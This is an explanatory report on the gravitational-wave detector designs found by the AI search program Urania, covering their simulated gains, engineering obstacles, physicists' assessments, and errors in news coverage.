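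The team made each calculation twice, with and without thermal noise. Thermal noise dominates at low frequencies, so it matters most for heavy black holes, which produce the lowest-frequency signals. The calculation without it shows how far the designs could reach if better mirror coatings eliminated this noise. All the gains in the table at the start of this section also exclude thermal noise, so the calculation that includes it gives a more realistic estimate of what the low-frequency design could do.

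The cube law does not hold at these distances because space has expanded while the signal was travelling and black holes have not merged at the same rate throughout cosmic history. According to *A Cryogenic Silicon Interferometer for Gravitational-wave Detection*, Voyager should already detect stellar-mass black holes from the whole era in which they are thought to have merged. For many of these sources, a more sensitive detector would therefore mostly provide clearer signals and few new ones.

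Caltech Experimental Gravity estimates that the broadband designs would make the observable volume for merging black holes 2 to 5 times as large, depending on the design. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, these mergers could be detected 1.3 to 1.7 times as far away, much less than one might expect from the peak sensitivity gain of 4.2.

### The Detector Zoo

Krenn and colleagues published the designs that beat the re-optimised Voyager in an online repository, the Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo. They plot each design's average gain against its complexity, which they define as the number of settings that still matter after simplification. A second axis shows the cube of the gain as an estimate of the increase in observable volume. Most points are designs that Urania found and simplified automatically, and three stars mark the designs the team simplified by hand.

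Physicists can use the plot to look for a design that is simple enough to understand and still worth having. Caltech Experimental Gravity notes that some designs outperform LIGO with fewer optical components. It also claims that the versions simplified by hand keep most of the improvement. That is hard to reconcile with the post-merger design, which loses half its sensitivity when simplified, reducing the estimated volume by a factor of eight.

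The number of designs is unclear. The text of the December 2023 preprint repeatedly gives 50, but its own breakdown adds up to 59:

| Target | Designs |
| --- | --- |
| Broadband | 7 |
| 10 to 30 Hz | 10 |
| Supernova | 3 |
| Post-merger | 39 |
| Total | 59 |

The plot's caption also gives 59, while the abstract has "more than 50". The preprint's total is probably 59, since both the breakdown and the caption support it. When the journal version appeared in April 2025, *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, described the Zoo as 50 top-performing designs. Caltech Experimental Gravity uses "50+". The 50 could be a selection from a larger set, or a round number that stayed in the text while the collection grew.

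Whichever count is right, it overstates the number of separate ideas. Most of the designs that the team examined in detail share the same L-shaped transducer. Two thirds of the 59 designs are for post-merger signals. The collection also includes variations in the starting grid, readout position, permitted path lengths and noise sources considered in the search. Some designs outperform Voyager with thermal and seismic noise included. Others resemble LIGO's present layout, and Krenn and colleagues suggest these as candidates for near-term upgrades.

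The three supernova designs are a small sample. Their low average gain of 1.6 may mean that Voyager's layout is already hard to beat in that band, but the team may also have used less computing time there.

### Reconciling the published figures

Press coverage and the researchers' own accounts give several other figures, which appear to conflict because they describe different quantities. Nobody has measured any of these predicted gains on a real detector.

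| Figure | Quantity | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 or 15% | Sensitivity | LIGO as built |
| 2.2 to 5.3 times | Peak sensitivity in a chosen band | Re-optimised Voyager |
| 5.0 to 9.5 times | Peak sensitivity in a chosen band | Original Voyager |
| About 50 times | Volume in which post-merger signals are detectable | Re-optimised Voyager |
| "More than an order of magnitude" | "Range of detectable signals" | The best known next-generation detectors |

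The smallest figure comes from Adhikari, who told Quanta Magazine that LIGO would have had "something like 10 or 15%" better sensitivity all along if the AI's ideas had been available during its construction. By the cube law, that would mean 33 to 52% more detections. Adhikari was describing a hypothetical past, but the estimate appears in a picture caption in the same article as a claim that a layout would make the LIGO detectors 10 to 15% more sensitive.

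The article does not explain how Adhikari arrived at the estimate. It may be much lower than the others because a real detector has noise that a better optical layout cannot remove. For example, if quantum noise makes up a quarter of the total noise power, reducing its amplitude by a factor of four improves sensitivity by only 14%. The estimate is also for an all-purpose instrument, while the larger gains come from designs for specific frequency bands.

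The 50-fold increase is the later counterpart of the preprint's 68.7-fold figure. Krenn and colleagues give it as "up to 50-fold" in their NeurIPS abstract, and Caltech Experimental Gravity advertises it as "50× more Universe". The cube roots of 50 and 68.7 are about 3.7 and 4.1, so a difference of about 10% in average sensitivity is enough to account for the gap, although neither source explains the change. The 50-fold figure is the better one to quote because it is more recent and the researchers use it themselves.

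The 50-fold increase applies only to the best post-merger design, although Kuthunur writes more generally that the new designs could expand the observable volume of the universe by a factor of 50. The post-merger design would detect what happens after the collision in up to 50 times as many neutron-star mergers. It would not find 50 times as many mergers overall, because detectors can pick up the signal from before the collision at much greater distances.

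The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light expects the "range of detectable signals" to grow by more than an order of magnitude, but it does not define "range". If the word means distance, the claim is too strong, because the best average gain in sensitivity is about 4 and the highest peak gain, against the original Voyager, is 9.5. The post-merger design's factor of 50 supports the claim if "range" means volume or the number of detectable events.

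## What stands between the designs and a working detector

The gains in the previous section come from simulations that assumed ideal beams, exact component values and no thermal noise. Krenn and colleagues revisited some of these assumptions after the search and had to change the simplified designs because of thermal noise.

### Coating noise and the size of the light spot

Krenn and colleagues calculated the coating noise of the simplified designs and found it unacceptably high in those with short cavities with 10 g mirrors. The noise is high because the light spot on these mirrors is small. A spot with twice the radius averages over four times as many of the coating's random ripples, which halves the noise amplitude.

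Short cavities tend to have small spots. In a cavity of length $L$ with two identical mirrors, each with radius of curvature $R$, the spot radius on the mirrors is

$$w=\sqrt{\frac{\lambda L}{\pi}}\,\left(1-g^2\right)^{-1/4},\qquad g=1-\frac{L}{R}.$$

The stability factor $g$ must lie between −1 and 1, or the mirrors fail to refocus the light and the beam escapes. Close to either limit the spots become large, but so does the effect of any error. If one mirror tilts by a small angle $\theta$, the beam moves across the other by $\theta L/(1-g^2)$. These are the values at a wavelength of 2 µm:

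| Cavity length | $g$ | Spot radius | Coating noise, relative to first row | Beam shift for a tilt of one microradian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 cm | 0.9 | 0.38 mm | 1 | 0.0005 mm |
| 5 m | 0.9 | 2.7 mm | 0.14 | 0.026 mm |
| 5 m | 0.999 | 8.4 mm | 0.045 | 2.5 mm |
| 4 km | 0.9 | 76 mm | 0.005 | 21 mm |

Krenn and colleagues therefore raised the minimum length from 10 cm to 5 m and reoptimised the simplified designs to show that they could reduce thermal noise and still beat Voyager's quantum noise. For the thermal calculation, they assumed $g=0.999$ in the short cavities with 10 g mirrors, 0.99 in the neutron-star design's 100 m filter cavity, and 0.9 everywhere else.

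Moving from 0.9 to 0.999 cuts the coating noise by a factor of three, but the beam then moves 95 times as far for the same tilt. In general, halving the noise this way makes the beam 16 times as sensitive to tilt.

The team calls its stability criteria conservative and cites an experiment that ran a short cavity at $g=-0.999962$. The table partly supports this view. Relative to its spot size, the beam in the 5 m cavity moves about as far as the beam in a 4 km arm, and LIGO already holds its arm mirrors steady to about a billionth of a radian. But the experiment did not use freely hanging 10 g mirrors. The mirrors' curvature also has to be very accurate, because a 5 m cavity with $g=-0.999$ needs a radius of curvature of 2.501 m and becomes unstable at 2.5 m, which is 0.05% less.

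Large spots also conflict with lightweight mirrors. In the supernova design's 17 m cavity, $g=0.999$ gives a spot radius of about 16 mm. A mirror would have to be nearly 8 cm wide to lose no more than 5 parts per million of the light past its edge. A silicon disc of that width weighing 10 g would be less than a millimetre thick. It would bend easily, but the simulation treats each mirror as a rigid mass.

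### Better coatings for low frequencies

In the broadband and supernova designs, most of the remaining thermal noise comes from the 4 km arms, whose cavities cannot be made longer. Krenn and colleagues conclude that the broadband design needs better coatings to make full use of its gains at low frequencies.

If, for example, coating noise and quantum noise were equally large in Voyager at some frequency, a new layout that reduced only the quantum noise, by a factor of four, would lower the total noise by a factor of just 1.37. If both detectors had coatings with half the noise, the new layout would be 2.0 times as sensitive as Voyager.

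Caltech Experimental Gravity is more optimistic on its project page, which states that the three simplified designs have no more thermal noise than Voyager and that this noise stays below the quantum noise in each. The preprint is the better source because it gives the assumptions behind the calculation and states that the broadband design needs improved coatings.

Krenn and colleagues suggest coatings based on amorphous silicon, which has low mechanical loss. Sun, Kuns and colleagues (2026) report in *LIGO A♯*, the plan for LIGO's next major upgrade, that amorphous silicon still absorbs too much light, but that adding a few per cent of hydrogen greatly reduces the absorption and also lowers the mechanical loss. Another approach puts materials with low mechanical loss but high absorption deep in the coating, where little light reaches them, and less absorbent materials near the surface.

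For A♯ itself, the team is counting on a different material, a mixture of titanium and germanium oxides. It should halve the coating noise of Advanced LIGO, and small samples have achieved a 40% reduction. Crystalline coatings might cut the noise by 75%, but A♯ needs them 30 cm wide and manufacturers have made them only up to 20 cm. These figures are for glass mirrors at room temperature, so they do not apply directly to Voyager's cold silicon mirrors.

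### How precisely the parts must match the plan

Manufactured mirrors never match their specifications exactly. Operators can correct for some errors by adjusting the lasers, the squeezers and the phases of the light, but they cannot easily change a mirror's transmission, mass, optical loss or distance from the next mirror. Krenn and colleagues ran two tests on each of the three simplified designs to find out how much such errors matter.

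In the first test, they changed one parameter at a time, by 1% and by 0.1% in each direction. After each change, an optimiser used the adjustable settings to recover as much sensitivity as possible. The score was the change in the base-10 logarithm of the average sensitivity. A score of −0.2, for example, means the noise is about 1.6 times as high relative to the signal.

Recalibration made up for most of the changes, but a few parameters remained highly sensitive. Caltech Experimental Gravity reports that some beamsplitter reflectivities must be accurate to about 0.1%, while others tolerate errors of 10%. For the broadband design's corner beamsplitter, which reflects 95.2% of the light, 0.1% is less demanding than it sounds, because an error of that size would change the transmission from 4.8% to 4.7% or 4.9%. A 0.1% tolerance on the transmission itself would be stricter, requiring the manufacturer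 to keep it between 4.795% and 4.805%.

The second test is closer to what a builder would face, because every part has some error. In 100 trials for each design, the team randomly changed all the parameters by relative amounts of about $10^{-3}$, $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$, then recalibrated. For a 4 km arm, these errors are 4 m, 40 cm and 4 cm, which surveyors can easily avoid. For the 10 g mirrors, they are 10 mg, 1 mg and 0.1 mg.

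All three designs clearly lost sensitivity, but Krenn and colleagues judge that they are "not unreasonably sensitive to parameter changes". Whether a loss is acceptable depends on how large the design's advantage was. A score of −0.2 would cancel the average 1.6-fold advantage of Urania's best supernova design over the re-optimised Voyager, unless similar errors also reduced Voyager's sensitivity.

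Caltech Experimental Gravity takes the recalibration results as a sign that the gap between a paper design and a buildable instrument is narrower than it first appears. This is reasonable for errors in transmission or mass, but the tests leave out errors in curvature and alignment. The simulated optimiser can also calculate the sensitivity after every trial adjustment, whereas operators have to get the detector running before they can measure it. Krenn and colleagues suggest including robustness in the loss function, so that a future search would avoid fragile designs from the start.

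### Cooling a 10 g mirror

The supernova and neutron-star designs combine mirrors of very low mass with strong light. Krenn and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to keep the mirrors cold.

A mirror hanging in a vacuum loses heat mainly by radiating it. At Voyager's temperature of 123 K, even a perfect radiator gives off only 13 watts per square metre. A 10 g silicon disc 3.3 cm wide and 5 mm thick has a surface of about 22 square centimetres, so it can get rid of at most 0.03 W. Caltech Experimental Gravity assumes that a surface absorbs about one part per million of the light. At 40 kW, the power that Bai and colleagues considered for their amplifier, the mirror would absorb 0.04 W and warm up. A 200 kg mirror has several hundred times the surface and can radiate roughly 14 W, while 3 MW of light would deposit only 3 W in its coating. (The thin, wide disc from the earlier example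 would radiate about four times as much as the small one, which would help with the heat but not with the bending.)

As an alternative, Krenn and colleagues suggest optical refrigeration, which Drori, Adhikari and two colleagues had studied in 2022 for an optomechanical amplifier. A suitable material absorbs laser light and re-emits it at a slightly shorter wavelength, so the light carries away more energy than it brought in. The extra energy comes from the material's heat. In a detector, the refrigerator would also have to avoid adding noise to the mirror's motion.

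### Locking and controlling the cavities

A detector works only while all its cavities are at the right lengths. The mirrors start out swinging freely, and bringing the cavities to those lengths is called locking. According to *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping* (2025), present detectors have hundreds of mechanical and optical degrees of freedom to stabilise, and tides and ground vibrations disturb the mirrors by roughly 13 orders of magnitude more than a loud gravitational wave does.

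LIGO first steadies its long arms with green light, then brings the main beam into resonance, a process called locking. Krenn and colleagues do not provide a locking procedure for their designs. The supernova design would need one for the arms, the ring, the filter cavity and the small cavity inside the ring. These share light, so moving one mirror changes the signals operators use to control the others.

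The 10 g mirrors would also move as the light built up. A 40 kW beam pushes a mirror with a force of $2.7\times10^{-4}$ newtons. If a 10 g mirror hung as a pendulum that swings once a second, the beam would displace it by 0.7 mm, or more than 300 wavelengths. A 200 kg mirror hung the same way would move only 2.5 µm under a 3 MW beam. The control system would have to counteract the push throughout, while also suppressing the instability of the optical spring.

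Light can also tilt a mirror if the beam lands off centre. Sun and colleagues calculate that in A♯, which has 105 kg mirrors, the torque from the light exceeds the stiffness of the suspension above about 1.1 MW. With LIGO's present 40 kg mirrors, this happens at about 300 kW. Heavier mirrors help because they are harder to turn. A 10 g mirror with the same proportions as A♯'s would have about five million times less rotational inertia. The torque would also be smaller, because the cavity is shorter and holds less power, but probably by a much smaller factor.

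Krenn and colleagues reply that many of the spaces between optics in the designs can be arbitrarily short, so several optics could share one suspended platform, which would leave fewer separate positions to control. They also say detailed studies of controllability will be critical.

**Control noise.** The sensors that measure mirror positions are noisy, and the control system turns that noise into real motion. *Extending Ground-Based Gravitational-Wave Sensitivity to 5 Hz* (Ubhi, Koponen and colleagues, 2026) identifies two control noises as dominant in LIGO below 30 Hz. One comes from keeping the arm mirrors aligned and the other from controlling lengths, mainly because the beamsplitter moves. Urania's 10 to 30 Hz designs target this range, and much of the broadband design's improvement is also at low frequencies.

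Better sensors could improve sensitivity in the same low-frequency range without a new layout. Ubhi and colleagues tested new sensors at LIGO's facility at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their laser position sensor is about 100 times as precise as those now in LIGO's suspensions. In a simulation of a LIGO-like detector, the new sensors together improved sensitivity by up to a factor of ten at 10 Hz. Urania's best low-frequency design improves on the re-optimised Voyager by at most a factor of 2.2, in a calculation that leaves out control noise.

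Deep Loop Shaping addresses the problem with software, using reinforcement learning to train a controller. In a test at LIGO Livingston, the controller reduced control noise between 10 and 30 Hz by more than a factor of 30. AI has therefore already improved part of a working detector, but by controlling the existing layout rather than designing a new one.

### Lost and misshapen light

Urania's search assumes very little loss. The A♯ plan gives an idea of what experimenters expect to achieve in the 2030s:

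| Loss | Urania's search | LIGO A♯ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Round trip in an arm | 10 parts per million from two mirrors | 75 parts per million |
| Round trip in a filter cavity | 10 parts per million from two mirrors | 30 parts per million |
| Squeezed light on its way in | No separate loss | 4% |
| Readout | No separate loss | 3.5% |

At 75 parts per million, an arm holding 3 MW would need 225 W from its laser, more than the search allows.

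Faraday isolators may be a bigger problem. Sun and colleagues put the loss of today's best isolators at 0.5 to 1% per pass. Krenn and colleagues give a loss of 5 parts per million per optical element and list no higher value for isolators. If they applied that figure to isolators, real ones would lose at least a thousand times as much light as the designs assume. An isolator at the readout does little harm to a design, but one inside a loop, as in the broadband design, can weaken the light on every pass.

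The 10-decibel limit on squeezing, on the other hand, looks modest. A♯ would start with 18 decibels at the source to have 10 left at the readout.

Some of A♯'s losses come from poor mode matching. Each cavity accepts a beam of a particular width and curvature, and light with the wrong shape enters higher-order modes, which have several bright patches instead of one round spot. This light may be lost, or may later interfere with the main beam and degrade the squeezing by an amount that depends on frequency. A♯ would use deformable mirrors to match its cavities. Urania's designs have unusual chains of cavities, from several metres to 4 km long, and each connection would need similarly careful matching. Urania models only one mode, so it cannot calculate how much light these designs would lose through poor matching.

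Heat makes matching harder because the arm mirrors absorb a little light, expand and act as weak lenses. Sun and colleagues warn that, without compensation, heat distortions and tiny absorbing spots in the coatings can reduce the maximum power in an arm by up to 50%. They plan to correct the mirrors' shape with several kinds of heater.

### Noise that the search left out

Caltech Experimental Gravity says the model still omits several effects, including parametric instabilities and noise from the suspensions, the ground, changes in local gravity and alignment control. It expects that adding them may change which layouts are best.

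The effect depends on the frequency band. Krenn and colleagues consider seismic noise negligible for the supernova and neutron-star designs, which operate above 200 Hz. Below 30 Hz, almost everything on the list matters. In A♯, heat-driven motion of the suspension fibres alone would contribute $7.5\times10^{-24}$ per root hertz at 15 Hz. The standard quantum limit for 200 kg mirrors is about $5.5\times10^{-24}$ at that frequency, so a detector with A♯'s suspensions would gain little there from a large reduction in quantum noise. Heavier mirrors and better fibres would reduce the suspension noise, but they have to be designed along with the optics.

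Krenn and colleagues propose that later searches include more noise sources, higher-order modes and heat distortions in the loss function. The program could also design the suspensions and cooling systems together with the layout. Each addition would make the simulation slower.

### LIGO A♯ and the existing layout

The LIGO Scientific Collaboration has chosen a different design, A♯, for its next major upgrade. Sun and colleagues described it in August 2026, and the collaboration aims to install it in the early 2030s, after the next observing run.

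A♯ keeps the Michelson layout with arm cavities, power recycling, signal recycling and a filter cavity for the squeezed light. It also keeps room-temperature glass mirrors and a 1064 nm laser, rather than adopting Voyager's cold silicon mirrors. Each mirror would weigh 105 kg instead of 40 kg, and each arm would hold 1.5 MW of laser power, about four times as much as in the last observing run. Observed squeezing would rise from 6 to 10 decibels.

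These improvements alone should increase the number of detected mergers by a factor of four to eight compared with A+, the upgrade now in progress. A conventional layout is attractive because engineers know its problems and can reuse the buildings, vacuum system and much of the vibration isolation. Mirrors much heavier than 105 kg, such as the 200 kg ones that Urania's search allows, would need stronger isolation platforms, which Sun and colleagues call a major endeavour with minimal additional benefit.

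A♯ uses none of Urania's distinctive ideas, such as the L-shaped transducer, the 10 g mirrors and the ring that returns the signal to the arms. The A♯ paper does not cite Krenn and colleagues, although Adhikari is an author of both papers. It describes a possible wideband version for higher frequencies, but that version uses a retuned filter cavity and a signal-recycling mirror with 5% transmission instead of 32.5%. It would be less sensitive at middle frequencies.

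A specialised detector could still be useful alongside A♯. Sun and colleagues expect that reliable measurements of the signal after a neutron-star merger will probably require larger observatories, such as Cosmic Explorer, which would have much longer arms. Urania's neutron-star design is meant to detect that signal with 4 km arms.

Krenn and colleagues say that most of their designs would need neither extreme changes to the LIGO sites nor new kilometre-scale vacuum tubes, which makes them candidates for later upgrades. The broadband design would be harder to build within those limits, because its 3 km filter cavity would have to share a tube with one of the arms or be much shorter and therefore lose more light.

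### The state of experimental testing

Krenn and colleagues report no laboratory test of any of the designs, and Sun and colleagues mention no prototype based on one. In their follow-up work, Klimesch and Krenn also use computers to search for detector designs.

Physicists usually test a new technique on a small prototype before installing it in an observatory. The transducer would probably be the easiest part to test. Two short arm cavities and a highly reflective beamsplitter would be enough to check that the carrier cancels at the open port while the signal adds up. Moving the end mirrors slightly in opposite directions could simulate a gravitational wave. The same setup would also show how closely two separate lasers can stay synchronized.

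The supernova design's amplification would be much harder to test because it depends on suspended 10 g mirrors under strong light inside a loop of cavities. A smaller, lower-power version could still show whether the loop amplifies a signal more than it amplifies the noise, and whether a control system can keep the loop stable.

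## How physicists have judged the designs

Most of the published opinions on the designs come from the people who worked on them. Rana Adhikari, who led the optimisation of LIGO's detectors in the mid-2000s, told Quanta Magazine that nobody could make sense of the first results: "they looked like alien things or AI things", with "no sense of symmetry, beauty, anything". The team found ways to clean up the output, but Adhikari would still have called the resulting design ridiculous if a student had proposed it. After months of analysis, he concluded that "we really needed the AI".

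In the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's announcement, Mario Krenn describes an era in which "machines can discover new super-human solutions in science" and people have to work out what the machines have done. "Super-human" is fair if it means that the designs beat a well-tuned Voyager in simulation, but Voyager is only one human design, and it is meant for general use. A harder test would compare the supernova design with Voyager combined with the optomechanical amplifier that Adhikari and others proposed in 2019, since the amplifier and the supernova design both use very light mirrors. Krenn and colleagues do not make that comparison.

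Aephraim Steinberg of the University of Toronto gave the best-known outside opinion of the designs to Quanta Magazine. Steinberg argues that thousands of people have thought deeply about LIGO for 40 years, so anything new from the AI is "something thousands of people failed to do". Steinberg is an expert on quantum optics, the physics behind most of the designs' advantages, but the Quanta article quotes no detector builder from outside the team.

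There are a few indirect signs of what other detector physicists think of the designs. Krenn and colleagues thank Haixing Miao for reviewing their manuscript. Miao co-authored Zhang's L-shaped detector and was well qualified to judge it, but they don't say whether he thinks anyone should build the designs. *Physical Review X* accepted the paper, so its referees presumably found the calculations sound and interesting. The plan for LIGO's next major upgrade uses none of the distinctive ideas, but this is only weak evidence against them, because an upgrade due in the early 2030s has little room for untested optics.

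### New ideas or known ones

The argument against calling the designs novel is that physicists already knew most of the techniques, including variational readout, optical springs and L-shaped detectors. The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light itself says the researchers rediscovered many known techniques in the program's solutions.

The strongest reply is from Krenn and Champion (2026), who argue in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* that if a machine's solution outperforms the best human ones, it must contain new ideas that people can learn from. Heather Champion is a philosopher of science who works with Krenn in Tübingen.

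An AI-proposed design can outscore a human one even when the human designers didn't overlook a useful idea. It may simply have better settings, which is why the re-optimised Voyager is an important baseline. Its score may leave out a problem that human designers had to solve, such as control noise. Or it may use an idea that they knew about and had reasons not to adopt. For example, the advantage of variational readout over ordinary squeezing disappears at losses of about 10%, so a designer who expected such losses had reason to leave it out.

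Steinberg's argument has a similar limit, since it covers only what is new. It doesn't apply to the main technique in the broadband design, but it works better for the supernova design, whose ring arrangement does appear to be new. Even so, the word "failed" suggests that thousands of people were looking for such a layout, when most of them were probably working on getting the existing layout to perform.

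Physicists had a similar disagreement about MELVIN, Krenn's first program. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) reports that Robert Fickler, who worked on the resulting quantum experiment, thought the program contributed speed more than creative insight. He felt that the group could have come up with the idea too, but acknowledged that it hadn't.

Krenn's supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, thought a bias toward symmetry had held the group back. They wanted a symmetric quantum state, and the program proposed an asymmetric experiment to produce it. Adhikari's complaint that the detector designs lacked symmetry may reflect the same bias. But symmetry is also useful in a detector, and Urania's search did not favor designs for benefits that its score leaves out, such as being easier to align.

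New combinations of old ideas can also be valuable in themselves. Krenn and Champion cite the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who distinguishes three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploring an existing space of ideas, and transforming that space. Urania can do something like the first two but not the third, because people fixed the components and the laws of physics before the search began. Krenn seems to accept such a limit, since he told Quanta Magazine that it is hard to see how such programs could produce a paradigm shift like Einstein's theory of gravity.

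A quantum experiment shows how much the first kind can achieve. Krenn's student Sören Arlt used a later program, PyTheus, to look for a better way to entangle two particles that have never interacted. The resulting design looked nothing like Zeilinger's 1993 method, and Krenn was convinced it was wrong. It used ideas from another field, multiphoton interference, and was simpler than Zeilinger's. A separate mathematical analysis confirmed that the design should work, and in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported building it successfully.

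Krenn and colleagues write that the detector designs include ideas or generalisations "never explored by human researchers before", which goes further than claiming new combinations. The supernova design supports this claim better than the broadband design does.

### Whether a design counts before anyone understands it

The German magazine Spektrum ran an article headlined "KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht" (AI designs experiments that no human understands any more). According to its summary, an AI model has found a better design for gravitational-wave detectors, but nobody understands why it works.

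In an essay, Krenn and Champion write that the team analysed the designs for half a year and could calculate their performance by hand and with software, but "failed to understand why they worked". This is hard to reconcile with the original paper, which explains the main principles of three designs. The two accounts could both be right if the essay is about the whole collection, or about an early stage of the work.

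How physicists judge the designs also depends on what counts as understanding. Krenn and Champion use a definition by the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, under which scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it and can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculations. Physicists can test each design separately against this definition.

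The broadband design does well because a physicist can work out on paper in a minute, without running Finesse, how to adjust it for heavier arm mirrors. If the mirrors' mass doubles and the laser power stays the same, the light moves them half as far, so the frequency at which $K=1$ falls by a factor of $\sqrt2$, for example from 56 Hz to 40 Hz. The filter cavity's linewidth has to shrink by the same factor, so if the cavity stays 3 km long, the transmission of its input mirror should go from 1% to about 0.7%.

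The supernova design passes only in part, because its explanation does not predict how large the amplification is, and the neutron-star design does worse. Spektrum's summary is therefore wrong about the broadband design, partly right about the supernova design and most accurate about the neutron-star design.

In *AI's black box problem*, a July 2026 feature for *Physics World*, Claire Malone asks whether physics is entering an era of discovery without understanding. Malone writes mainly about machine-learning systems that find patterns in data, where researchers may be unable to tell how a model reached its result, and does not discuss the detector designs. David Sutherland, a theoretical physicist at the University of Glasgow, tells Malone that reproducibility matters more than interpretability. Admir Greljo of the University of Basel argues that people could check even a fully autonomous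 AI scientist by repeating its calculations and testing its predictions.

Urania's designs are easier to check than the output of such a model. Each one is a list of mirrors, lasers and distances, and every step of the calculation uses known physics. Anyone can download a design from the Detector Zoo and simulate it again. As calculations, the designs do well by Sutherland's standard. A design may still lack a short explanation of why its particular list performs so well.

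But repeating a simulation confirms only what the simulator predicts. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026), in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, warn that if a simulation leaves out some physics, the error can spread through everything that depends on it. (Lukas Heinrich also co-wrote the *Nature* review.) A second simulator would catch programming mistakes, but if it also treated every beam as having one ideal shape, it would miss the same losses. Grosso and colleagues also note that decisions about data collection are largely irreversible, because no later analysis can recover information that a detector never recorded. Mistakes in a detector's layout are therefore especially serious.

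*Why AI systems are most useful as designers of new scientific tools*, a commentary published in Nature on 17 August 2026, suggests a different way to judge the designs. It argues that new instruments have often led to breakthroughs, and that helping to design them might be AI's most important contribution to science. If so, the designs may be useful before anyone can explain how they work, just as Galileo observed Jupiter's moons through a telescope before Kepler published a theory of how its lenses worked.

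Galileo could check his telescope by pointing it at a distant building. Nobody can check a four-kilometre detector that easily, so understanding why a design works is much more valuable. An explanation gives engineers a reason to believe that the design will still perform well with real losses and imperfect mirrors, and it shows them which part to test first. It seems reasonable to call an unexplained design a discovery about what the simulated components can do, but calling it a better detector requires either a working prototype or an understanding good enough to justify building one.

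Krenn's group has been trying to make designs easier to understand. Krenn and Champion describe how de Regt's definition led to Theseus, the graph-based program of 2021. In one case, the researchers immediately saw why a solution worked for simple quantum states and extended it to more complex ones. In February 2026, the University of Tübingen announced an AI that writes readable code for a whole family of experiments instead of proposing one setup at a time (*AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics*). A similar program for detectors might produce a rule that gives a layout for any chosen frequency band, and physicists could see from the rule which parts depend on the band.

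Krenn and Champion would also like a "Teacher AI" that explains solutions, answers questions and sets exercises. The Max Planck Society describes a related test for whether an AI understands a theory, in which a referee tries to tell students taught by the AI from students taught by a human. Urania could not take this test because it produces no explanations.

### How much people contributed

In the Live Science opinion piece *AI may accelerate scientific progress*, a philosopher of science objects that AI models do not learn directly from the world and that their human designers have to "tell" them what it is like. Urania fits this description well, since people wrote Finesse over many years, chose the components and their limits, selected the frequency bands and defined the score.

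The physicists also changed the search rules when they did not like the results. Quanta Magazine reports that the AI could at first design detectors hundreds of kilometres long with thousands of elements, far beyond the limits of the published search. The physicists also added test frequencies and raised the minimum cavity length in response to flawed designs.

Simplifying the designs also took judgement, because people had to recognise what groups of parts did. The search achieved the neutron-star design's high performance, and people gave up some of it to make the design clearer.

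However, none of these decisions specified putting a laser at the far end of each arm or sending the signal back through a ring. The experts who set up the search had not proposed those layouts themselves. Adhikari would have rejected one of the designs if a student had brought it to him, which is good evidence that he had not deliberately built the answer into the search.

The grid may have favoured the L-shaped transducer without anyone intending it, though. Each cell has a beamsplitter surrounded by mirrors, which provides most of what the corner of the L needs. Lasers can enter only from the edges of the grid, so it is natural to shine them through the far ends of the arms. Grosso and colleagues argue that machine learning cannot avoid inductive bias, the built-in assumptions that steer a system towards some answers over others. Urania is not a learning system, but its grid has a comparable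 effect. Repeating the search with a differently shaped template would help measure that effect by showing whether the L still appears in most of the best designs. It would also be useful to compare Urania's designs with what detector physicists could produce in a few months using the same simulator, components and score.

Credit has become a more pressing question as AI systems do more of the work. MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* examines how AI companies tend to present their systems as discoverers rather than as tools like a microscope. Its main example is Anthropic's announcement on 23 September 2026 that a system of 950 Claude agents had made its first discovery in molecular biology. Some critics reply that new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing collection of tools.

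Urania has a weaker claim to be a discoverer than such systems do, because it did not choose the problem, question the score or interpret the results. But it is more than an ordinary tool, since it chose the layouts, which is usually the designer's job. According to the University of Tübingen's *Mario Krenn on AI in Science and artificial scientists* (2025), Krenn wants to build artificial scientists in the long term but still cannot imagine science without humans.

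Credit is also due to the physicists whose ideas the program rediscovered. HotHardware's *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined* (2026) reports that Sarah Demers, who chairs Yale's physics department, considers properly crediting intellectual breakthroughs vital to the field's integrity. Demers, who is co-writing a policy statement on AI for the American Physical Society, was speaking about physics in general. By that standard, Krenn and colleagues do better on the broadband design, where they cite the earlier work on variational readout, than news reports that mention only unnamed "Russian physicists".

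### Errors in news reports

The most serious error is the claim that AI has already improved LIGO. The Digital Speaker's *AI Designed a Physics Experiment So Bizarre* says an AI "just made it 15% better". Nobody has installed any of Urania's designs at LIGO, and 15% is the upper end of Adhikari's estimate of how much better LIGO could have been in the past. The article's full headline also says thousands of scientists missed the design for 40 years, but its text says the AI rediscovered decades-old Russian theory.

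Quanta Magazine's headline, "AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work", can mislead readers because the article covers both an entanglement experiment that works in a laboratory and a gravitational-wave detector that works only in simulation.

The *Nature* paper is a review of earlier papers, whose evidence ranges from finished experiments to simulations. HotHardware writes that researchers "in the study" demonstrate that AI can find setups better than human designs, but those demonstrations come from the earlier papers.

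The Debrief's headline, *“Scientists Don’t Yet Fully Understand” These Intriguing New Gravitational Wave Detectors*, is more accurate than Spektrum's because "fully" allows for the explanations the team has found. The article's opening sentence is less accurate, since it says the designs have left scientists with new questions about the cosmos, when the new questions so far are about the detectors.
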